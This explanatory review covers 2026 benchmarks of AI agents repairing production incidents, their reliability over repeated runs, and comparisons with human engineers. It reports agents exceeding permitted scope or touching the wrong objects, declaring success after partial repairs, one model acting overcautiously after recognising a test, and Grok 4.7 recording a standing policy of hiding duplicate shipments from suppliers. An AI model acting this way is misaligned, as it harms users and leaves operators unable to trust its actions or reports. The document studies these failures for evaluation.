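Of the other 672 trials, 340 failed because the service had not recovered and 329 because they failed a safety check. Leftover damage, such as duplicate records, was a more common cause of failed recovery than an unfinished restart. The most common safety failure, in 145 trials, was moving a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38 trials, the agent made a repaired connection pool too large.

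Fu and colleagues conclude that agents don't know when to stop, but that doesn't mean agents should simply wait longer. Among trials with the full repair, 71.7% passed when the agent declared success within two minutes of its last correct action, compared with 18.6% when it took ten minutes or more. Within the same task, agents that stopped within two minutes usually did better than those that took five minutes or more, by 20 percentage points on average, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference. Many of the slower agents were still changing things, and trials with further changes passed less often (53.0%) than trials without them (69.6%).

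These are correlations, and an agent that still sees errors has good reason to keep working. After a correct fix, an agent should probably watch the service under load, clear up any remaining damage, and otherwise leave the system alone.

Agents also stopped after finding only part of the problem. Twelve of the tasks contain more than one fault. In 595 trials on these tasks, the agent carried out part of the reference repair, and it declared the job complete in 549 of those trials. Only 15 of the 595 passed.

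The paper's totals are slightly inconsistent, but the finding holds either way. Its results tables contain 1,139 passes, while its analysis of failures implies only 1,052. Even if all 87 missing passes came from trials with the full repair, 36% of those trials would still have failed, compared with the 41% implied by the figures above.

More reasoning helped little, if at all. For the eight models with five levels of reasoning effort, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled, from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from a loss of 4.8 percentage points to a gain of 13.8. A team with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on monitoring the service after the repair than on more reasoning, although nobody has tested that directly.

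The models also fail in different ways. Between a quarter and a third of the two GPT-6 models' failures were trials in which the agent never declared that it had finished, often because the hour ran out. Agents had no dedicated clock, which may have contributed. For Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7, a similar share of failures came from changes outside the permitted settings. The GPT-6 models need a way to track time, while tighter permissions would help the other three more.

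A score of 64.3% does not mean that an agent has a 64.3% chance of repairing a typical incident. Thirteen of the 20 tasks run on the chat application, and the tasks were designed to expose weaknesses in leading models, which probably lowers the scores. On the other hand, somebody injected every fault and knows how to repair it, whereas a real incident may have no known repair. Each set-up had only three attempts per task, and results on single tasks vary widely. Across all effort levels, Astra failed all 15 attempts at a task in which messages slow down and then storage does, while Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15. On a task with a distracting storage volume, Astra passed 14 of 15 and Opus 5.5 passed four. Each trial also ends after a single incident, whereas faults keep occurring in SRE-Marathon. Unlike in DBA-Bench, a benchmark of database repairs, no people attempted the tasks, so the score can't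 be compared with an engineer's.

### From a correct diagnosis to the wrong action

An agent can also fail earlier, when it chooses what to do. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice on its own, using R2Act, a set of 302 incidents on Online Boutique. The model receives logs, events and metrics, then names the faulty service, the type of fault, and one recovery action with its target. A program compares the action with a list of valid plans for that incident.

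The 39.5–62.0% rate of invalid actions after a correct diagnosis, quoted earlier, is for five models whose prompts included retrieved reference material. Without that material, the same models chose an invalid action in 59.1–75.3% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. They did well when the repair was a routine action, such as restarting a failed pod or adding copies of an overloaded service. They did worse when they had to change something other than the service itself. For example, a faulty routing rule that sends errors to users has to be rolled back, because restarting the service doesn't fix it.

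But the figures probably exaggerate the problem. Of the 302 incidents, 96 were faults in the domain name system (DNS), which services use to find each other's addresses. The five models named the right service in at least 88% of these cases but produced no valid plans. Qi and colleagues explain that the plans often left out the required dependency. Across all faults, about 30% of the invalid plans contained a plausible operation but did not meet the rules for a complete plan, so the benchmark partly measures whether a model fills in every required field. A fixed table that assigns one action to each type of fault produced valid plans in 59.9% of incidents when given the correct diagnosis, compared with 60.5% for the best of the five models.

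Qi and colleagues also ran one model's plans on a live cluster. All 146 of its valid plans restored service, which suggests that the list of valid plans is sound. But they counted a recovery only if the plan was already on the list, so the experiment can't show whether any of the other 156 plans would have worked.

An agent on a live system can also see whether its action helped. In SREGym, agents that had diagnosed the failure correctly failed to repair it in only 11–32% of cases, depending on the agent and the noise. They also repaired 22–62% of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. The chance to observe and retry probably makes up for many poor first choices, though the comparison with R2Act is rough because the tasks and models differ.

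### What agents do when the instruction is vague

On a production system, each retry can also damage something. The risk grows when the agent has to guess what to act on, and messages during an incident are often vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as rolling back a release, silencing an alert or deleting old code branches. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it described the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether it placed the action on a contained system or on shared production. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across versions.

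The abstract reports that, among runs in which the agent acted, 55.8–67.8% violated at least one boundary, meaning that the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Over all runs, the rate was 27.0–46.3%, which is still high for agents that received no malicious instructions.

Vague targets caused the most harm. When the instruction identified the target uniquely, agents made exactly the right change in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that could refer to several objects, such as "the old one", that fell to 8.6%, and agents touched a wrong object in 75.1%. The possible damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared production.

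Agents could ask which object the user meant, but how often they did varied by model and harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38–45% of its runs, and DeepSeek v4 in 1.7%. One small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, but they did not test this separately.

Agents exceeded the necessary scope most often in the tasks closest to incident response. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control, and in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. In these tasks, a change to one shared setting can affect many services.

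These rates apply to unsupervised agents, because Ji and colleagues switched off all requests for approval. They also used mostly small models that newer ones have since overtaken, and replaced heavy tools such as the Kubernetes command line with imitations. A larger model with an approval step would probably do less damage. But approval helps only if the person notices the mistake, and Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of the requests they see.

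In the shop's incident, an engineer who tells an agent to "clear the stuck queue" might want it to send the 18,000 payment confirmations slowly, but the agent could read the instruction as permission to delete them. Naming the queue and the intended result takes a few more seconds and removes the kind of ambiguity that these agents handled worst.

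## How reliable are agents over repeated runs and continuous operation?

An agent on call will handle the same kinds of failure many times, and new faults will sometimes arrive before it has dealt with earlier ones. The live benchmarks above mostly report an average over a few attempts, and each attempt ends after one incident. In tests with more repeats, the share of tasks that agents complete every time is far lower than their average success rate. In a test of business tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts but solved only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 tries. There is less evidence on continuous operation. In SRE-Marathon, where faults keep arriving, agents completed almost no repairs in time, though they ran on low-cost models and faced about one new fault per minute.

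### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work where a company needs the right result every time.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.9, the agent is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but its chance of succeeding all ten times is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Pass@k suits work where someone can discard the failed attempts, such as writing code that has a good test suite. During an incident, an agent can also try again, but its failed attempt may already have emptied a queue or restarted a database.

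*τ-bench* estimates pass^k from a limited number of runs. For each task, it calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, then averages these shares over tasks. For example, five runs of a task form ten possible pairs. If four of the runs succeeded, six pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

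The 35% applies when every task has the same 90% chance of success. Suppose instead that an agent always repairs the online shop's connection pool but repairs a failing disk in only 80% of attempts. Its average success rate is still 90%, but its pass^10 is 100% for the pool and about 11% (0.8^10) for the disk, which averages to about 55%. An agent that always solves nine tasks and never solves the tenth has a pass^k of 90% for any k. Results on a mix of tasks are therefore not independent, because a success makes it more likely that the task is easy for this agent and that the next attempt will succeed too. GPT-6 Astra's results on Incident-Arena's tasks are uneven in this way.

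But the 35% figure holds if the agent faces ten different incidents, each drawn at random from the same mix. Each incident then has a 90% chance of success, even if the tasks differ widely. So pass^k is most useful for failures that recur and pass@1 for a run of unrelated ones, though a real rota has some of both.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and internal IT requests, running each model 20 times per task. The study checked the final state of the databases, including any changes the agent should not have made.

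| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks every time and averaged 36% on the rest. If its successes had been spread evenly across the tasks, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Qwen3.8-27B was only 15 points behind on single attempts, but it consistently solved less than a quarter as many tasks. On 78% of the tasks, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A company could hardly plan around such an agent, since almost any request might fail.

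Some of this variation may come from the test, because the simulated user that answers the agent's questions may word its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues also report that many failed attempts made valid changes to the data and ended without an error, so an operator who watched only for error messages would have missed them.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. Tasks in the middle group need either a better agent or a person to check the result.

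### What a clean record proves

An agent that succeeds in 20 out of 20 runs could plausibly still have a failure rate as high as about 15%. If an agent fails with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

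If an agent succeeds in all 20 test runs of a task, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 14%, so it might still fail one time in seven. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%. To show a success rate of at least 99.9%, a tester needs about 3,000 runs if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

The main obstacle to running 3,000 trials is finding 3,000 different incidents. A company that has ten a week would need almost six years to collect them. The trials would cost only about $10,000 at Incident-Arena's prices, even at the highest reasoning effort.

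Running the same few incidents repeatedly does not make up for testing so few. Suppose an agent always repairs half of all incidents and never repairs the other half. A tester who runs ten incidents 100 times each gets 1,000 results, but the last 99 runs of each incident only repeat the first. The 95% margin of error is about ±31 percentage points, the same as if each incident had been run once. With 1,000 different incidents, it would be ±3 points.

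Real agents' results vary somewhat between runs of the same task, so repeats help a little. If a benchmark has m tasks with r runs each, the variance of the average score is (B + W/r)/m, where B is the variance between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of one task. Adding repeats reduces only the W/r term, while adding tasks reduces the whole variance. Opus 5 made 10,140 attempts at the business tasks, 20 per task. If those attempts had been independent, its average score would have a margin of error of ±0.9 points. Because its results differed so much between tasks, the margin is at least ±2.8 points, so the 10,140 attempts measured its average no more precisely than about 1,100 single attempts at different tasks would have.

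The same applies to clean records. An agent that passed all 20 Incident-Arena tasks on every one of 150 attempts would have 3,000 clean runs, which would be strong evidence that it handles those 20 incidents reliably. But even if the 20 were a random sample of a company's incidents, the agent might still fail every time on up to 14% of the others.

### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it has not, based on twelve measures that they meant to be independent of the success rate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

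| Dimension | What the measures cover | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix and order of actions, and similar costs | Low for all models. Agents choose similar actions but vary the order |
| Robustness (3) | How much success drops with tool faults, new data formats or reworded instructions | Most models cope with faults and formats. Many still do worse after rewording |
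| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches results and separates successes from failures | Calibration has improved. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break a rule, and how severe the violations are | Recent models break fewer rules. Severe violations are rare |

Each robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal rate, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80 tasks normally and 72 when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.9. Sensitivity to wording matters because engineers write hurried messages during an incident.

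The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while success rates rose much more.

Agents can get much better at succeeding repeatedly without scoring higher on the measure of consistency described earlier, (2p − 1)², because it gives an agent that always fails the same top score as one that always succeeds. Suppose a newer model raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 80%. Both models score 0.36 for consistency, but the chance of five successes in a row has gone from 0.03% to 33%, and an operator would notice that change. So the study shows that an operator can't tell from the success rate alone whether the remaining failures have become easier to predict, not that agents have made little progress at succeeding repeatedly.

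The evidence also comes from only one harness per benchmark. Flawed tasks can distort the scores. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because they contained errors such as wrong answer keys. When those tasks were included, agents looked more overconfident because some of their confident, correct answers were marked wrong.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Repeated runs still start from a healthy system each time. SRE-Marathon, published by Tian and colleagues in September 2026, tests how agents handle continuous work. Over an hour, a program injects about 60 faults into one of three demonstration applications (Online Boutique, TrainTicket or a 20-service shop spread over two zones). The rate of new faults quadruples by the end of the hour, and the test then continues for half an hour without new ones. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak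 of 10 or 11.

The program picks faults from a catalogue of 700, in proportions taken from a study of serious incidents at a large cloud service. Code bugs are the largest group, at 27%. Many faults are plausible changes to code or settings, like the online shop's new connection limit. The code changes pass the service's own tests and go out through the normal release process.

The agent gets a growing list of alerts from 44 rules, but it isn't told when a fault begins. It must work out which alerts belong together, which is difficult because 39% to 76% of them, depending on the application, could have come from more than one active fault. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes and gives it 110 seconds to work. Each start is a new process, but the agent keeps a private workspace for notes.

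For each fault, the agent can pass three stages. It correlates the fault by reporting an incident that contains at least one of the fault's alerts. It locates the fault by naming exactly the right service and the faulty item, such as a setting or a code change. It repairs the fault if its action leads to a verified recovery while the fault is still active. Let a, b and c be 1 for each stage passed and 0 otherwise. The Marathon-Score is

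100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3,

where d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation at any point in the run. The products mean that a stage earns credit only if the agent also passed the earlier ones.

Suppose an agent faces 60 faults. It groups the alerts correctly for 45, locates 20 of those 45 and repairs 4 of those 20. The 4 repaired faults score one point each, the 16 that were located but not repaired score two thirds, and the 25 that only had their alerts grouped score one third. The total is 23 points out of 60, or a score of 38.3. One attempt to delete the benchmark's namespace would halve that to 19.2. An agent that grouped every alert correctly and did nothing else would score 33.3, so a score of 40 does not mean that the agent resolved 40% of the incidents.

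The best of the ten methods scored 41.3. Tian and colleagues ran nine of them on two models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, uses a fixed lookup table instead of a language model to assign an action to each type of alert, such as a rollback when errors increase. The table below shows six of the methods. The stage results are for Kimi K2.5, except for Runbook's.

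| Method | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Score, Kimi K2.5 | Score, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 | 31.3 |
| Runbook | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 (no model) | – |
| ORBIT | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 25.6 | 25.9 |
| ReAct | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| Claude Code | 37.9% | 5.0% | 0% | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Codex | 23.1% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 8.1 | 20.4 |

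No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, and it did so three times in six runs. In one case, a bad release broke the checkout service while four other faults were active. Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service had recovered two minutes before the fault was due to end.

Keep-agent relies on the model less than most of the other methods do. Fixed rules group the alerts by the component they name, and the model then makes one call to propose causes and repairs. Codex and Claude Code had to group the alerts themselves, and they missed most of the faults when running on Kimi K2.5. On recorded data, by contrast, Codex beat every purpose-built agent. The likely reason for the difference is that 110 seconds is too short for a long investigation, but the benchmark also disabled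 the shell in which Codex normally runs its own code.

Memory alone was not enough. Tian and colleagues designed ORBIT to keep an agenda, a list of open incidents and a record of past actions between starts. ORBIT grouped alerts about as well as Keep-agent but never changed the system.

The agents that acted usually chose the right service but applied the wrong fix. With Kimi K2.5, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted a service with an active fault, but the fault was never repaired. As faults accumulated, agents also spent more of their effort writing incident reports. ReAct's reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per start, while its queries to the system rose only from 8.9 to 13.8.

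It is less clear whether the agents helped or harmed users, because the measured differences may be mostly chance. Tian and colleagues compared the amount of failed or slow traffic in each run with the amount in a run without an agent. With Kimi K2.5, Codex had 132% as much, so users appeared to be worse off. OpsMem, a diagnosis method that made only five changes in three runs, had 124% as much, and ORBIT had 93% without changing anything.

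### How much of the failure is due to the schedule?

The short time limits in SRE-Marathon probably explain much of why Keep-agent made so few repairs. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, and a repair no longer counts after that. An agent that starts every two minutes therefore gets between two and six chances to notice a fault, find its cause and fix it. Keep-agent's few repairs took about eight minutes, the midpoint of the time allowed. The engineer in the shop's incident did a competent job but needed 21 minutes, so that repair would not have counted in SRE-Marathon. In ordinary operation, a faulty setting stays until somebody changes it, so a late repair is still worth a lot.

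Ordinary services also don't break once a minute. Tian and colleagues say that they chose the schedule to put agents under stress and not to match a typical hour. They ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on easier schedules too, in which each fault stayed until the end of the run:

| Faults per run | Correlated | Repaired | Passed all three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
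| 10 | 72.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

The same agent went from repairing half of the faults to almost none, while its ability to group alerts barely changed. The comparison doesn't show whether the number of faults or the time available caused the drop, because the easier runs differed in both, and also in the interval between starts.

Results also depend on the model. Tian and colleagues kept each run below $8 and acknowledge that neither model is among the most capable. On SREGym without noise, Stratus repaired almost twice as many problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5. A stronger model would probably raise the SRE-Marathon scores too, but it might also be slower, and the time limit would then lower its score more.

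The ranking is uncertain because each method had only one run per application on each model. ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 when it repeated the two-zone shop with different draws of faults. The main comparison is fairer because all methods faced the same draws, but a gap of a few points is still weak evidence that one method is better. The strict rule for locating a fault also lowers the scores, because a correct diagnosis gets no credit if the benchmark doesn't list its wording.

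People did not attempt the same schedule, so the 41.3 can't be compared with an engineer's score. One engineer facing a new fault every minute would surely leave many unrepaired too. The better evidence of a weakness in the agents is that a table of fixed rules, given the same alerts and deadlines, outscored eight of the nine methods that used a model, whichever of the two models they ran on.

### Keeping a business going for a simulated year

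Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can follow a plan for much longer than SRE-Marathon, which lasts about 90 minutes. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran a simulated vending machine, which involved simple steps such as ordering stock and setting prices. Every model had some runs in which it stopped doing the job properly, and these failures had no clear link to when its context window (the text it can consider at once) filled up.

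In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent can use notes and reminders to track its plans. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

The leading models now keep functioning throughout the year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Progress has been quick, with the Grok models rising from $35 (Grok 4.3) to $10,537 (Grok 4.7), according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

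The balance depends on more than coherence. Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, which is direct evidence of coherence, but also that they got good prices from suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending operations, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Newer models also don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5, but this difference alone doesn't establish that it is worse at long tasks.

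Claude Fable 5.2's result shows how much other factors can affect the score. The model came twelfth, with $9,628, after it worked out that it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. According to 新智元, Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, and Fable 5.2 also had trouble keeping track of earlier events. Live tests of incident response may have the same problem, since an agent that recognises Online Boutique has good reason to suspect that someone broke it on purpose.

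Delays and mistakes also matter much less in Vending-Bench than in operations work. The year is simulated, so an agent that thinks for ten minutes about a supplier's offer loses no sales, whereas a checkout service keeps failing while the agent thinks. A bad order costs a few hundred dollars, which the agent can earn back. The results suggest that the strongest models are unlikely to lose track of their work simply because a shift is long. We still know little about how these models would cope with six faults at once, because they have not been tested on SRE-Marathon.

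An agent's long-term memory can also preserve bad decisions. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had written into its notes, as a standing policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments from its suppliers. An on-call agent with a persistent workspace could similarly save a harmful shortcut as policy, such as deleting a queue to clear an alert. Every later shift would start with that note, but repeated runs that each begin with an empty workspace would never reveal the problem.

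## How do agents compare with skilled people on the same operational tasks?

In four studies from 2026, people and AI worked on the same operational or closely related tasks, and the people did better in all four. The gap in success rate ranged from about 75 percentage points for repairing live databases to about four for answering questions about graphs from past incidents. Speed is harder to compare because a failed attempt has no completion time, and an agent that works quickly but often fails can make outages longer.

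### Repairing live databases

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems and human database administrators (DBAs) on the same 106 faults in PostgreSQL databases. Each database was running under load, with logs and thousands of metrics to search. Before every run, the benchmark restored the database from a snapshot and checked that the scenario was set up correctly. A run counted as a safe pass if the repair broke no safety rule and either performance measurably recovered or the fault was gone.

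In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), the administrators achieved a safe pass on 99 of 106 faults (93.4%), and the best AI system on 19 (17.9%). Each scenario was run only once, but according to the paper, chance can't explain a gap this wide. The 95% intervals run from about 87% to 97% for the administrators and from 12% to 26% for the best system.

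Averaged over all eight AI systems, 32.7% of runs reached the right diagnosis, 19.6% repaired the fault and 12.4% did so safely. More than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety rule. Still, the safety rules explain only a small part of the gap, because four runs in five would have failed without them. Most runs did not reach the right diagnosis. In Incident-Arena, by contrast, agents carried out the full reference repair in more than half of trials. The eight AI systems safely repaired 19.6% of the faults labelled easy and 7.6% of those labelled hard.

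The administrators' score also helps validate the benchmark, since it means the verifier accepts a repair for at least 99 of the faults. However, Fu and colleagues found no sign that DBA-Bench tests repairs again after a wait or a restart, so some of the repairs that passed, whether by agents or administrators, might not have lasted.

The kind of human performance behind the 93.4% is less clear, because the paper's abstract calls the people a "Human DBA reference" without giving their number, experience, tools or time. An administrator who can spend half a day on each fault sets a much higher standard than one who has an hour. Familiarity also matters, because an engineer who has seen a fault before can go straight to the likely cause, whereas current agents start each incident without knowledge from earlier ones, as *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) points out.

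### Answering questions about incident graphs

People and models are much closer at reading graphs, which is a smaller part of the job. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 multiple-choice questions about metrics from 63 incidents at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. The questions cover whether a graph contains an anomaly, when it started, how large it was, and whether it came before an anomaly in a second graph. The researchers established the right answers from discussions that Datadog's engineers had about these graphs while working on the incidents.

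Four of Datadog's time-series researchers, two of them experts in monitoring data, provided the human baseline. After scoring at least 90% on 16 practice questions, they answered a random quarter of the benchmark (188 questions). The experts averaged 72.7% and the other two 69.7%. GPT-5, the best general model in the study, scored 62.7%, and a specialised model that Datadog had trained scored 63.9%.

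The ten-point gap between the experts and GPT-5 is misleading because GPT-5's score covers all 750 questions and theirs covers only 188. In the paper's error analysis, GPT-5 got 58 of those 188 questions wrong, a score of 69.1%. That is about level with the non-experts and less than four points behind the experts on the same questions. With so few questions, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

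Xie and colleagues also calculated the score an expert and a model could get together if a perfect judge picked the right answer whenever either gave it. The score was 87.2%, which they call a "superhuman frontier". But their counts suggest that a second expert would have helped just as much. Both experts were wrong on only 23 of the 188 questions, so at least one was right on the other 165, or 87.8%.

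A model might still be useful as a cheap second reader, because it makes different mistakes from the experts. GPT-5 correctly answered 11 of the 23 questions that both experts missed. The experts tended to misread fine details or the instructions, perhaps because the task was tedious, while the models lacked domain knowledge or gave inconsistent answers.

In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compared security analysts who had help from an AI agent with analysts who did not. Dropzone AI, which sells the agent, commissioned the study. This kind of trial can show whether an agent helps analysts, but not how well it would do without them.

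*TimeRLM* (Zumarraga, Steno and colleagues, 2026) more recently tested GPT-5.5 on part of ARFBench, the 306 questions about the properties of a single anomaly. In one set-up the model received only a plot, and in the other it could also analyse the data with code.

| Question | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, plot only | GPT-5.5 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which metrics are affected? | 77.8% | 66.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 60.5% |
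| When did it start? | 67.9% | 64.3% | 44.6% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| When did it end? | 75.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 71.9% | 65.6% |
| How large is it? | 60.5% | 60.5% | 65.8% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| What type is it? | 72.4% | 61.5% | 59.6% | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| All five | 67.7% | 63.2% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 61.4% |

The largest human advantage was in identifying the affected metrics. More than half of it disappeared once GPT-5.5 could run code, so that part of the gap came from the harness rather than the model. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because the human scores for this kind of question come from only about nine questions. Across all five kinds of question, GPT-5.5 with code scored about two points below the non-experts and six below the experts, though the people answered only a sample of the questions.

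A question-and-answer test leaves out most of the work of handling an incident. It supplies the relevant graph and a short list of possible answers, while an engineer has to decide which of thousands of graphs to open. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that ARFBench has no questions about what to do next, such as whether to add capacity, or about whether a recent deployment caused the anomaly. Abou-Amal, Cohen and colleagues add in *Introducing ARFBench* that each question is a single exchange, not an investigation. In the online shop's incident, a model could correctly answer that checkout slowed down at 14:06 without ever looking at the list of recent changes. The format may also have lowered people's scores, since engineers can normally zoom in on a graph or run another query.

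### Why average completion times mislead

High accuracy can take a lot of time. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a test that uses data from industrial machines, one expert scored at least 0.96 on each of the first two levels, where the best model scored 0.68. The expert took two working days to build tools and answer 60 questions, or about 15 minutes per question. That pace might be acceptable for a machine that is slowly wearing out, but it would be too slow for an outage that prevents a shop's customers from paying.

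A fair comparison needs repair times as well as success rates, but the usual average, which covers only successful repairs, is a poor way to report those times. Suppose a person and an agent each face the same ten incidents, five easy and five hard. The person repairs each easy one in 10 minutes and each hard one in 70, an average of 40. The agent repairs each easy one in 12 minutes and never repairs a hard one, so its average is 12. It looks more than three times as fast as the person, although it was slower on every incident it repaired.

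Counting each failure as taking the full time limit doesn't solve the problem, because the average then depends on the limit. For the same work, the agent averages 46 minutes with an 80-minute limit and 66 minutes with a 120-minute limit.

Medical researchers have a better method. When a study ends, some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only that they survived at least that long. Similarly, if an agent is still working when its time runs out, the tester knows only that the repair would have taken longer. The tester can treat the run as cut off and report the share of all incidents resolved by each minute. In the example, the agent and the person have each resolved 50% by minute 12. By minute 70, the person has resolved 100% and the agent is still at 50%.

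A success rate with a time limit is one point on such a curve. Incident-Arena's best result, 64.3%, is the share of trials in which the agent made a successful repair within an hour. It doesn't show how many of those repairs were finished within ten minutes, which matters a lot to users of a broken service.

The calculation takes one more step when runs are cut off at different times. Suppose four of ten runs succeed within 20 minutes, and the test machine then crashes during two others. Of the four runs still going, two succeed by minute 40. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool for such data, multiplies together the share of runs left unresolved at each stage. Here that gives 6/10 × 2/4 = 0.3, so an estimated 70% of incidents are resolved by minute 40. Counting the crashed runs as failures would give 60%, and leaving them out would give 75%.

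The method works only if the reason for stopping a run has nothing to do with the incident, as when a machine crashes. If the agent itself ends a run without a repair, by giving up or wrongly reporting success, that run must stay in the count as unresolved. Suppose the agent in the first example gives up on each of the five hard incidents at minute 10. If the tester treated those runs as cut off, only runs on easy incidents would remain at minute 12, and the method would estimate that the agent resolves 100% of incidents.

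Timing must also start at the same event for the agent and the person. If the agent's time is counted from the alert, the person's should be too, including the minutes it takes to wake up and log in. Published human times often aren't measured this way. The delays in OpenAI-Proof Q&A may include waiting, and some researchers use human working time only to gauge how difficult a task is for AI.

### What happens if the agent tries first?

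A company can let an agent try to resolve an incident first and call an engineer if the agent fails. Suppose the agent resolves 60% of incidents and takes 10 minutes whether or not it succeeds, while an engineer always needs 40 minutes. The engineer handles the remaining 40%, so the average incident takes 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26 minutes, which is 14 minutes less than if the company called an engineer immediately.

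This assumes that the agent's failures do no harm. If each failure adds 60 minutes, for example because the engineer first has to restore a deleted table, the average rises to 10 + 0.4 × (40 + 60) = 50 minutes, and the company would do better without the agent. The two policies break even when each failure adds 35 minutes, because 0.4 × 35 equals the 14 minutes that the agent saves on average when its failures are harmless.

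More generally, if the agent succeeds with probability p and takes a minutes, the person takes h minutes, and each failure adds D minutes of damage, the average is

a + (1 − p)(h + D).

Trying the agent first is faster on average when p is greater than (a + D)/(h + D). With the times assumed above, the agent has to resolve more than 25% of incidents if its failures do no harm, and more than 70% if each failure adds an hour. The best system in DBA-Bench, at 17.9%, is below both thresholds. Trying it first would lengthen the average outage from 40 minutes to about 43, even if it never damaged anything.

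The average also doesn't show that some incidents take longer to fix when an agent tries first. If the agent's failures do no harm, 60% of incidents end after 10 minutes and the rest after 50 minutes, while all of them end after 40 minutes if a person responds immediately. A company that has promised its customers to fix every outage within 45 minutes might reasonably prefer to have a person respond immediately, even though the average is slower.

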